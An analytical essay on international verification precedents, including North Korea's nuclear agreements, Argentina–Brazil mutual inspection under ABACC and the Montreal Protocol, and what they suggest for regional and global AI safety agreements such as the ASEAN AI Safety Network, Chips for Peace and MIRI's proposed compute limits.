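In the American account, North Korea cheated on the 1994 agreement by pursuing enrichment. The Congressional Research Service (2002) recorded a general view that the enrichment programme was a major violation. It also noted that three senior officials, including the negotiator Robert Gallucci, had warned soon after the signing that secret nuclear work would end American obligations. The American reading is the stronger one, because the agreement commits North Korea to remaining in the NPT and to implementing a 1992 declaration with South Korea that bans enrichment plants. North Korea has a little room to argue otherwise,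 since the agreement freezes graphite reactors and related facilities and never mentions enrichment.

North Korea blamed American delay, with good grounds over the reactors and weak grounds over the oil. In June 2001, before the agreement collapsed, an internal American review recommended improving how the two sides carried it out. After the collapse, Washington actively pursued an end to the reactor project, according to Brookings (2006), which quotes a State Department spokesman in January 2004 who saw "no future" for it. The late reactors also do not excuse North Korea's covert programme, because it was already responding proportionately to the delay by holding back full inspection.

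The order of the steps is a further explanation. In September 2000 the IAEA concluded that it would need three to four years to check the 1992 declaration. Key reactor components were due in mid-2005, so inspectors had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to avoid delaying the reactors again. In November 2001 North Korea declined to let them start, citing the slow progress of the Agreed Framework, and offered a visit to one laboratory. The agreement set a deadline for full compliance but no date for the work to begin, so North Korea could defend its refusal from the text, and each side could justify its own delays by citing the other's.

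Leaving the most intrusive verification until last protected the suppliers' largest concession. They did not have to deliver the key reactor components before North Korea opened its records, and they never delivered them. But this order gave them no protection against a programme elsewhere. For eight years, inspectors could confirm that the frozen plants were idle but could say little about the rest of the country. The case also limits Baker's finding that strong nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The monitoring at Yongbyon did not grow, because North Korea could refuse each extension and still receive the oil.

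KEDO had supplied the oil in exchange for the plutonium freeze, but its board withdrew it to punish North Korea for uranium enrichment. That gave North Korea a reason, or a pretext, to restart the plants that inspectors had been monitoring. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, asked for an orderly transition from monitoring the freeze to ordinary safeguards, but North Korea ignored him. By Niksch's account, Yongbyon produced enough plutonium for several bombs between early 2003 and the summer of 2007. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003 and terminated the project in May 2006.

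### Why the next talks included the neighbours

The United States, China and North Korea met in April 2003. South Korea, Japan and Russia joined the talks in August, and China chaired them. The United States had negotiated the earlier Agreed Framework with North Korea, while South Korea and Japan paid for most of the reactor work. Neither China nor Russia had belonged to KEDO.

China's absence had mattered most, because China could replace aid that the others cut off. Manyin and Nikitin describe how North Korea moved between food donors in search of the loosest conditions. In the mid-2000s, China and South Korea increased their food aid and asked for little monitoring, which allowed North Korea to roll back the World Food Programme's stricter checks. Bringing every large donor into one negotiation was meant to prevent this.

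The regional talks worked only in part. North Korea boycotted them twice between 2004 and 2006, for nearly a year each time. Niksch reports that both times China gave North Korea substantial aid, investment and credit to bring it back, so North Korea could gain from a boycott.

### "Action for action"

In September 2005 the six governments agreed on principles in the *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005). North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes and to returning to the NPT and IAEA safeguards "at an early date". The United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking North Korea. The other five said they were willing to supply energy, and all six agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". They agreed to carry out these commitments in phases, under the rule of "commitment for commitment,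 action for action".

Under the rule, each side takes a step as the other does, so that neither gets far ahead. This incremental exchange with short steps was a sensible response to a framework whose main reward lay nearly a decade away. But the statement did not list the steps and, as Arms Control Wonk (2005) noted, it left their sequence and verification to later meetings. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, before the six parties had settled either.

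The six countries agreed on the first steps in February 2007. North Korea would shut down and seal Yongbyon in return for 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. If it then disabled the plants and declared its nuclear programmes, the other five would raise the total to one million tonnes of oil or its equivalent, such as steel for repairing power stations, with each country responsible for 200,000 tonnes of that total.

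In July 2007 IAEA inspectors confirmed that five facilities had shut down. Disablement, which meant removing or altering equipment so that a restart would take months, began that autumn with American technicians on site. By June 2008 eight of the eleven disablement steps were complete. By March 2009 the donors had delivered about 745,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and equivalent aid. Russia, China and the United States supplied their full shares and South Korea most of its share. Japan supplied nothing because it would not send aid until North Korea resolved the cases of Japanese citizens it had abducted.

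North Korea submitted its declaration on 26 June 2008. It reportedly listed 30.8 kilograms of plutonium, while American intelligence reportedly estimated 50 to 60. It left out how many bombs North Korea had and where it made and stored them. North Korea addressed enrichment only by acknowledging American concerns in a confidential note. The same day, President Bush lifted one set of trade sanctions and announced that he would remove North Korea from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism after 45 days if it accepted verification.

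### The 2008 dispute over written rules

The parties now had a declaration but no agreed way to check it. Niksch notes that neither of the 2007 agreements mentioned nationwide inspections, and finds no evidence that a further bilateral deal, reached in Singapore in April 2008, set out a verification system. In July the six parties agreed to facility visits, document reviews and interviews with technical staff. Any other method needed the consent of all six, so North Korea could veto it.

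The same month, Washington proposed inspections at sites throughout North Korea. North Korea replied that inspectors could visit only the Yongbyon facilities it had declared. When the United States kept it on the terrorism list in August, North Korea stopped disabling the plants. In September, it had the IAEA remove its seals from the reprocessing plant.

Christopher Hill, the American negotiator, flew to Pyongyang in early October and came back with narrower terms. Inspectors from the other five countries would have access to the declared sites at Yongbyon, but to undeclared sites only by "mutual consent". The five would have to decide unanimously, and the IAEA would only advise. On 11 October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

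A month later North Korea pointed out that the written agreement did not mention sampling, the removal of nuclear material for laboratory analysis. The State Department then acknowledged that its understanding on sampling was only verbal. This was a serious gap because samples could have helped test the plutonium figure in the declaration. North Korea had reason to know what such analysis could reveal, since in 1992 the IAEA's measurements had contradicted its earlier declaration. In December North Korea rejected a Chinese compromise text, and both the disablement and the oil shipments slowed.

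The final break had other causes besides sampling. Kim Jong-il, North Korea's leader, had suffered a stroke in August 2008, and the army became more visible in policy afterwards. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, the Security Council criticised the launch, and North Korea quit the talks in response. IAEA inspectors left on 16 April, and North Korea carried out its second nuclear test on 25 May.

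### Comparing the two attempts

| | Agreed Framework | Six-Party Talks |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium production stopped | About 8 years | About 21 months |
| Main rewards | Annual oil, then two reactors | Up to a million tonnes of oil or equivalent, sanctions relief |
| Physical steps | Freeze, storage of used fuel | Shutdown, then partial disablement |
| Who could block | Either signatory, Congress, KEDO's members | Any of six governments |
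| IAEA role | Continuous monitoring of frozen plants | Monitoring of the shutdown, advice on the declaration |
| Never reached | Check of the 1992 declaration | Agreed sampling, free access to undeclared sites |

The later talks sequenced the early steps better. North Korea received fuel in instalments as it disabled plants, and the disablement set it back further than a freeze could. According to estimates Niksch gives, North Korea could restart the reprocessing plant within two months but might need up to a year to restore the reactor and the fuel-making plant. But matching one action with another did not settle what counted as an action. North Korea held that it had earned its removal from the terrorism list by submitting a declaration, while Washington also wanted a means of checking it. The six would have done better to write the sampling rules in February 2007, when most of the fuel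 and all the sanctions relief were still to come. North Korea might have refused, but the other five would then have learned this after supplying at most 50,000 tonnes of oil.

The regional format increased leverage to some extent, since China now drafted compromises and Russia delivered oil. But the additional parties also brought unrelated demands. Japan refused to contribute, which left a gap of 200,000 tonnes of oil that the United States tried to fill with help from countries such as Australia and New Zealand. In October 2008, the United States also gave up a reward that it alone controlled, removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in exchange for terms whose most important element was not in writing.

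The veto did more damage to inspection than to aid. Other donors could still deliver fuel when Japan withheld its share, but no sampling took place once North Korea refused consent. Under Hill's terms, China or Russia could also have stopped an inspection that North Korea had accepted. In 1994, the two signatories had instead given the monitoring to the IAEA, which already had its own inspectors and procedures. The IAEA could not force its way into a closed site, but it could check its cameras without first getting five governments to agree.

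The bilateral exchange did better on these measures, mainly because it stopped plutonium production for more than four times as long. This is weak evidence against regional engagement, because the Agreed Framework relied on South Korean and Japanese money, and the United States and North Korea negotiated the decisive terms of 2008 between themselves in Singapore and Pyongyang. Neither attempt resembled an arrangement in which neighbours inspect each other.

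The second attempt was also harder. In 1994 North Korea was still in the NPT and had never tested a weapon, and the United States was asking it to stop making plutonium. By 2007 it had left the treaty, separated more plutonium and exploded a device, and the goal of the six-party talks was to have it give up finished weapons. The reward was also smaller, since the parties had put off any decision on a new reactor. In early 2009 North Korean officials said they would not trade their weapons for diplomatic relations and economic aid, and that any inspections must extend to American bases in South Korea.

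## Regional inspection in Argentina and Brazil, and the first regional AI safety bodies

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites since 1992 through a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Both had refused to join the NPT because, like India, they considered it discriminatory, but both joined within seven years of founding ABACC. The case is the strongest precedent for regional engagement. The Six-Party Talks included North Korea's neighbours, but none of the six countries inspected another under them. In 2025 Southeast Asian governments agreed to create a regional network for AI safety, but the developers that worry them are in other regions.

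### How two rivals opened their plants

According to *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022), Argentina and Brazil had competed for prestige for centuries without becoming mortal enemies. In the 1970s and early 1980s, military governments in both countries expanded their nuclear programmes, and American experts feared that one or both would build a bomb. The two countries also disagreed over plans for rival dams on the Paraná River, but they settled that dispute in 1979. In 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, which brought technical experts together, though neither government gave up the option of building weapons.

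Civilian presidents went further after Raúl Alfonsín took office in Argentina in 1983 and José Sarney in Brazil in 1985. In November 1985 they jointly declared that they would use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. In 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, an enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret, and the following year Sarney received Alfonsín at Aramar, Brazil's enrichment centre. The visits showed that each government was willing to let its rival into a plant it had recently been hiding, but they could not show that either programme was peaceful, because they involved no measurements.

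Nuclear Engineering International describes a joint committee that met every 120 days, alternating between Argentina and Brazil, to exchange technical information and reassure each side about the other's programme. A technical group designed a common system for counting nuclear material. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director at ABACC, told Dunlap that trust formed among engineers and technicians before it reached political leaders.

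The sequence resembles Osgood's graduated reciprocation, in which one side takes a small public step and the other responds with a similar one. Neither country had to pay the other, and either could have stopped after any visit without losing much.

On 18 July 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed the agreement that created ABACC. It took effect five months later, after both congresses had approved it, according to Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*. The agreement also banned "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which both countries had claimed a right to carry out. In December 1991 the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that placed all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. If the IAEA found a violation, it would refer the case to the UN Security Council, according to NTI, an American nonproliferation organisation.

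The four-party agreement took effect in 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both accepted full inspection by then, so joining the treaty required little more of them. For more than twenty years they had rejected these inspections as a condition of an unequal treaty, but they accepted them under an agreement they had negotiated as equals.

### What happens in an ABACC inspection

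Argentine inspectors check Brazilian facilities, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. ABACC lists 77 facilities under safeguards:

| Type of facility | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 9 | 2 |
| Uranium enrichment | 2 | 3 |
| Power reactors | 5 | 3 |
| Research reactors and similar assemblies | 7 | 8 |
| Research laboratories, storage and other | 28 | 10 |
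| Total | 51 | 26 |

Before a visit, inspectors go to ABACC for a briefing on the facility and collect their instruments and metal seals. The operator accompanies them on site. Afterwards they write a report, return the equipment and any seals they removed, and enter their data in ABACC's inspection database.

The inspectors' main task is to check whether the operator's accounts match the nuclear material on site. By Dunlap's count, ABACC carried out 114 inspections in 2020. Its inspectors weighed material 177 times, made 650 non-destructive measurements, and took 34 samples to test for uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. They also made 70 visits to check technical details of facilities' designs. They concentrate on the plants that would be most useful for weapons, such as Brazil's enrichment centrifuges and Argentina's natural-uranium reactors.

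All this costs about $5 million a year, which the two countries split equally. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so a Brazilian sample may go to Argentina for analysis. It has few permanent staff and draws on a pool of inspectors, 45 from each country according to IPS. The inspectors keep their jobs in the nuclear sector and work for ABACC only during missions. Fernández considers this an advantage over the IAEA, whose inspectors may not know a plant's technology in detail.

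Under this arrangement, an inspector may hesitate to accuse colleagues who will soon inspect his own workplace, and two governments that both want a good reputation could agree to overlook each other's violations. As a safeguard, IAEA inspectors take part in most ABACC inspections. They share some of ABACC's equipment, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions. Marzo reports that ABACC had performed more than 3,500 inspections by 2025, over 350 of them unannounced.

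The four-party agreement requires the IAEA to take account of ABACC's findings and avoid duplicating its work. Marzo, a safeguards specialist who has worked for ABACC, complains that the IAEA has never seriously discussed how to do so, and that it ignored proposals from experts its own director-general convened in 1999. About 37% of the IAEA's safeguards spending goes on countries that already have a regional inspectorate, ABACC or Euratom in Europe. He is probably right that the IAEA could save money by auditing some regional results instead of repeating the work. But if it relied too heavily on ABACC, the rest of the world would lose its main protection against collusion between Argentina and Brazil.

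### The waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco

Both countries also entered a wider regional treaty, and its rules for joining were unusual. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. By default, it would bind nobody until four things had happened:

1. Every state in the region had ratified it.
2. Every outside power with territory in the region had ratified a protocol covering that territory.
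3. Every nuclear-armed power had ratified a protocol promising to respect the zone.
4. The members had concluded safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

This protected cautious states from disarming alone, but it also let a single holdout block the treaty for everyone. The drafters therefore let any state waive the four conditions when it ratified, and the treaty applied at once among the states that did. By 1969 eleven states had used the waiver, enough under the treaty's rules to set up an agency to run it.

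Brazil ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1968 but withheld the waiver that would have let the treaty bind it before every state in the region had joined. Argentina signed without ratifying. In 1992 they and Chile, another holdout, won amendments that left special inspections to the IAEA alone, which eased fears about industrial secrets. The treaty took effect for all three in 1994. Cuba, the last state in the region to join, ratified in 2002, so without waivers the treaty could not have bound anyone until at least 35 years after it opened for signature.

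The waiver let willing states begin without the holdouts, who could still join later. It suits commitments that a state can safely keep even if its rivals do not. Most of the early members had no weapons programme to give up, so they risked little. For AI, a promise to report incidents could start this way. A government asked to limit the size of its training runs would more likely insist on the default rule, with nobody bound until its main competitors had joined.

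### Why it worked, and what it left out

Argentina and Brazil were each other's main nuclear worry, so each could give the other the reassurance it wanted. An Argentine inspector in a Brazilian enrichment plant could answer Argentina's questions about it, and Argentina admitted Brazilian inspectors to its own plants in return. Other countries had to give India and North Korea fuel, trade or sanctions relief in exchange for access, but Argentina and Brazil exchanged access for access, so no third country could undermine their agreement by withholding benefits.

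The generals in Argentina and Brazil began the cooperation and settled the dispute over the dams. The civilian presidents who followed deserve some of the credit, because they opened secret nuclear plants and then accepted outside inspectors. It also helped that neither country had yet built a bomb, since the option to build weapons is easier to give up than an existing arsenal.

Fernández and her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto told Dunlap that ABACC had needed compatible technical systems, confidence between political and military leaders, and a willingness on both sides to accept strict inspection. That willingness is rare. Dunlap counts 114 countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones but only two in ABACC.

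Neither Argentina nor Brazil had accepted an Additional Protocol by 2025, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor still urges Argentina to conclude one. Inspectors therefore lack the wider access to undeclared sites that a protocol can give. Engineers from the two countries who know each other's programmes well may be more likely to notice something odd, but they have no general right to search for it.

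Brazil has been the firmer opponent, saying it will not accept further obligations until the nuclear-armed states make progress on disarmament. It also guards its centrifuge technology, and in 2004 it kept IAEA inspectors from seeing its centrifuges in full. Its plan for a nuclear-powered submarine raises a further difficulty, because the four-party agreement allows special procedures for submarine fuel in place of ordinary safeguards.

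The Nuclear Suppliers Group then removed one incentive for Argentina and Brazil to accept wider access. When it tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing sales in 2011, it acknowledged the four-party agreement as politically equivalent to an Additional Protocol, according to a Brazilian policy text in the Cyber Policy Portal. That was a fair reward for two countries that already accepted more inspection than most, but it also let them substitute a regional arrangement for wider access. The suppliers could have treated the arrangement as a step towards that access instead.

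### The Middle East zone

Governments have tried for much longer to create a similar zone in the Middle East. Iran and Egypt proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone at the United Nations in 1974, and in 1990 Egypt widened the proposal to cover chemical and biological weapons. In 1995 NPT members endorsed the idea as part of the deal that made the treaty permanent. They later agreed to hold a 2012 conference on the zone, but it never took place. The United Nations has held sessions on the zone since 2019, but Israel and the United States have not taken part.

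Israel has not joined the NPT. Most experts believe it has nuclear weapons, though it has never acknowledged having them. It has long argued that peace and recognition must come before disarmament, while Arab governments want it to join the NPT first. An arms-control working group that included Israel and several Arab states discussed modest confidence-building measures from 1992, but it stalled in 1995 when Egypt and Israel could not agree whether to discuss Israel's nuclear programme.

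Reciprocal access would demand more of Israel than of most of its neighbours, because Israel would be exposing or giving up an existing arsenal while they would only be confirming that they had none. The region also has more than one rivalry, so even if Egypt and Israel inspected each other, Israel would learn nothing about Iran. Israel also has reason to doubt promises made under the NPT, because Iraq and Libya both secretly pursued nuclear weapons while they were members.

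The Tlatelolco waiver would not save the project, because a waiver works only if the early members gain something before the last holdout joins. Arab states could bring a zone into force among themselves, but they have already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the state whose weapons worry them would still be outside.

Peixoto thought parts of ABACC's system might still work in the Middle East, while Fernández was more doubtful. Dunlap sees India and Pakistan as a somewhat better match because both have nuclear weapons, though he thinks the will to accept inspections would be hard to find. They could build on a small commitment they already keep. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities under an agreement not to attack them. The exchange has not led to inspections in more than thirty years.

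### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Southeast Asia's AI network is also an information-sharing arrangement, but a looser one. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) makes decisions by consensus and avoids interfering in its members' affairs. Its leaders adopted the founding declaration of the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025).

The ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. It therefore cannot oblige a member to report an AI incident or a developer to submit a model for testing. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten participating states.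 Timor-Leste, which is not on the list, became ASEAN's eleventh member at the same summit, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026).

The declaration left ministers to settle the network's structure and funding. The US-ASEAN Business Council expected a headquarters in Malaysia in early 2026, with a dedicated secretariat and a governing council of senior ASEAN officials. In January Malaysia's digital minister confirmed that the country would host the secretariat (Free Malaysia Today, *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL*, 2026). But in July ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising that the network would be "formally established within this year" (Kao, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

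It had apparently not opened when ASEAN's leaders met in Manila in November 2026, and ASEAN does not appear to have announced a staff size or budget. The leaders adopted a declaration on AI for small businesses, which again encourages voluntary frameworks, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*.

ASEAN can make binding rules when its members want them. The day before the summit opened, ministers signed a digital trade agreement that Kao describes as legally binding and that includes cooperation on AI. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) argues for a binding AI agreement and cites ASEAN's 2002 treaty on smoke from forest fires as a model. But that treaty bound the countries that suffered from the smoke for a decade before it bound Indonesia, where most of the worst fires burned. Indonesia did not ratify it until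 2014, and the following year's fires were among the worst on record.

National governments are acting faster than the network. *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad* describes a Malaysian AI Safety Institute, announced in July 2026, whose duties include safety assessments and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

*Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* reports that the government is also preparing an AI governance bill. The digital minister told parliament that the institute's remit covers incident reporting and that the bill should reach lawmakers in early 2027, according to Sada El-Balad's *ماليزيا تطرح مشروع قانون لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام مجلس النواب*. If several members set up similar institutes, the network could help them compare results. For now, any power to demand a report would come from national law.

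### Regional bodies and absent developers

The European Union has gone much further. Its AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable models there to test them and report serious incidents. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 members, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. The treaty requires its parties to report on how they carry it out, but it lets them exempt national security work and creates no inspectorate. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is not binding.

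None of these regions has an arrangement like ABACC, in which the parties that worry about each other exchange access. Southeast Asian governments worry mainly about models from elsewhere. The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative* reports that many of them wanted to avoid relying too heavily on foreign systems when they met with Japan in January 2026, and it identifies American and Chinese companies as the leading developers. The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026) reports a November speech in which Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI is governed. Even if ASEAN's members inspected one another's laboratories thoroughly, they might learn almost nothing about the systems behind these concerns.

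ASEAN has begun to bring in the countries that build such models, though only for discussion. In September 2026, Chinese AI regulators met officials from all eleven members in Nanning, and leading AI companies from both sides attended. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026) reports that they discussed regional rules on AI safety, and that Vietnam proposed joint research and sharing risk assessment methods. Two months later, Malaysia called for closer cooperation with China on safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). These talks are the closest any ASEAN arrangement has come to including developers its members worry about, but there is no sign that a Chinese company has promised to report incidents or open a model to ASEAN testers.

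Japan is a more willing partner but matters less for this purpose, because it does not host the leading developers. The Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026) reports that Japan launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership with ASEAN in November 2026. The partnership involves exchanging information and good practice, according to 72news.ru's *Япония и страны АСЕАН осудили политику экономического принуждения* (2026), which relays the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

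The closest match to Argentina and Brazil in AI is the United States and China. They host most frontier developers, and each worries about the other's progress. They could in principle exchange access, but they share no regional organisation, and both already have the technology they would be opening to inspection.

Southeast Asian governments have less to trade, but they can pool their outside testing and share what they find. They also control access to a market of nearly 700 million people and to data centres that foreign companies want to use. A developer might withdraw its service from one small country that demanded incident reports, but it would find it harder to leave all eleven ASEAN members. To use that leverage, the members would have to agree on a common condition for access, which a voluntary network cannot impose.

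## Trade bans and payments for outsiders in the Montreal Protocol and draft AI agreements

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The protocol's members agreed on a common condition for access to their markets, which ASEAN's AI network cannot do. They also paid poorer countries to comply. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Several draft AI agreements combine the same two incentives.

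### The ban on trade with non-members

Every country benefits from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs. This is the free-riding problem behind Barrett's result that voluntary agreements tend to stay small. The negotiators' answer was to restrict trade. Under the original text, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reproduces in UNEP's *Article 4*, members undertook to:

1. ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, which it did on 1 January 1989;
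2. list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, within three years, and then ban imports of those too;
3. decide within five years whether to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents;
4. discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members, and give no new aid, credit or subsidies for exports that would help them make CFCs.

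The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the ban was also meant to stop producers from moving their factories to countries outside the agreement.

A trade ban hurts outsiders more as membership grows, because they have fewer countries left to trade with. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties had ratified it, and those parties had to account for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. By June 1990 it had about 60 parties, which made and used over 90% of those chemicals.

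A non-member could avoid the import bans without signing the treaty. Members could keep buying from it if it had submitted data showing that it fully complied with the limits and a meeting of the parties found that it did. A state that objected to the treaty on principle, as India objected to the NPT, could therefore keep trading with members by complying and reporting its data.

In 1993 the parties decided that they could not feasibly ban goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent retains no trace of it. A ban on products made with an outsider's AI would face the same difficulty, since software written by a prohibited model looks much like any other software.

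### The ten-year delay and the Multilateral Fund

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year had ten extra years to meet the limits. That was not enough to persuade China or India to join. When the parties met in London in June 1990, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, pointed out that two of the industrialising countries still outside the protocol held over a third of humanity. Their future CFC use mattered more than their current use, because it would grow once most of their households could afford a refrigerator.

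UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records objections from developing countries. India's delegate said that the original text discriminated against them, and another country's delegate objected that the protocol would hold them to consumption 70% below that of rich countries.

The London meeting tightened the limits from a 50% cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out by 2000, and created the Multilateral Fund to help pay for the phase-out. Under UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the fund covers "all agreed incremental costs" of developing members, meaning their extra costs because of the protocol. These include converting factories, buying patents, retraining workers and closing plants early. Rich members pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of contributions.

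Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set terms or award money on their own.

The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and the parties could add up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties". The terms did not name China or India, but few other outsiders could have justified a 50% increase. Britain similarly pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States would pay a quarter of the full $240 million, a total that was small compared with what the chemicals were worth to industry.

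A country qualified for money only after joining the protocol. The fund then paid project by project, so it could stop paying a member that stopped converting its factories.

Developing countries wanted guaranteed transfers of technology, but Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, told Parliament that governments could not guarantee this because they did not own the technology (Hansard (1990)). The parties instead agreed that a developing country could bring a complaint to them if a lack of money or technology threatened its ability to comply. Donors were also slow to pay. By June 1991 the fund had received $12.7 million of the $53.3 million pledged for that year.

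### Who joined, and which incentive moved them

China and India helped shape the terms before they accepted them. Forty-two non-member states attended the London meeting alongside 54 members, and at the end the Chinese and Indian delegations said they would recommend joining.

China joined on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). Within days the parties raised the fund to $200 million, according to the British government (Hansard, 1991). That year, one delegate looked forward to tearing up the articles on non-parties. India joined on 19 June 1992. In September 2009 Timor-Leste became the last UN member to join, and the original trade ban then had no country left to exclude. The protocol now has 198 parties.

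Money probably mattered more than the trade ban to China and India. Both stayed out while the protocol included only the ban and the delay, and both changed course at the meeting that created the fund. But the ban had not been fully tested, because it had only begun to apply in 1990 and did not yet cover finished products. Both countries also made their own CFCs and had huge home markets, so they could bear losing some exports.

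South Korea relied more on exports. In 1991 its delegation warned that sharp cuts could cause unemployment and unrest, but said the government had passed controls anyway and hoped for technology and money in return. South Korea joined in 1992. One would expect this if the ban worried exporters most, although the delegation itself cited concern about pollution.

The payments were modest. About a decade after the protocol, Down To Earth's *The road ahead* put the fund's total allocations at $570 million for projects in over 100 countries, with China the largest recipient and India second at about $40 million. Joining cost little partly because chemical companies had developed substitutes for CFCs, so countries could give them up and still have refrigerators. A country that agreed not to build frontier AI would probably have to be paid much more, because it would have to rent the technology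 from someone else or go without.

### How neighbours detected banned CFC-11

By 2010 the protocol had banned almost all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since about 2012, although they should have been falling.

An international team then looked for the source using air samples from one South Korean and one Japanese island. When concentrations jumped, the researchers used weather models to work out where the air had come from. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise. Environmental campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese foam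 makers who admitted using the gas. Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 the region's emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

China was a member by then, so the episode concerns the compliance condition. But the stations didn't need China's permission, and they would have detected a non-member's emissions just as well. They were slower and less precise than an inspector would have been. Emissions rose for about five years before anyone published the finding, researchers could trace the emissions to provinces but not to factories, and part of the global increase came from places that no station covered well.

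Electricity use, satellite images and chip shipments can reveal a large data centre in a country that has not signed any agreement, but they show little about what its chips are computing. They are the nearest equivalents to air sampling, since training an AI model releases no gas that a neighbouring country could detect.

### Chips for Peace

Advanced chips are the obvious thing for an AI coalition to withhold. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, July 2024) proposed an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

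Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home against catastrophic risks, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. An outsider, or a member expelled for breaking the rules, would lose access to chips, large-scale cloud computing and the parameters of high-risk models.

Members could choose from benefits such as subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to lead in saying what would attract them, partly because many poorer countries feel the IAEA's similar programmes fell short and partly because China may offer technology on easier terms.

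Benefit-sharing is riskier under an AI agreement than under the Montreal Protocol. A country that leaves the Protocol after converting its refrigerator factories takes nothing dangerous with it, but O'Keefe warns that a state could leave an AI agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. Offering reserved capacity in a data centre abroad avoids this, but recipients may consider it too unreliable to build an industry on because they know the host can switch it off.

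Each member would write common standards into its own law, rather than have an international body regulate companies directly, which O'Keefe doubts states would allow. International experts would then inspect or evaluate the results, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their own intelligence services. O'Keefe thinks this would work best if private companies do most frontier development, and less well if governments build the systems themselves or are lenient with a national champion.

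### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. MIRI's researchers believe that building superintelligence with current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent this.

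The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

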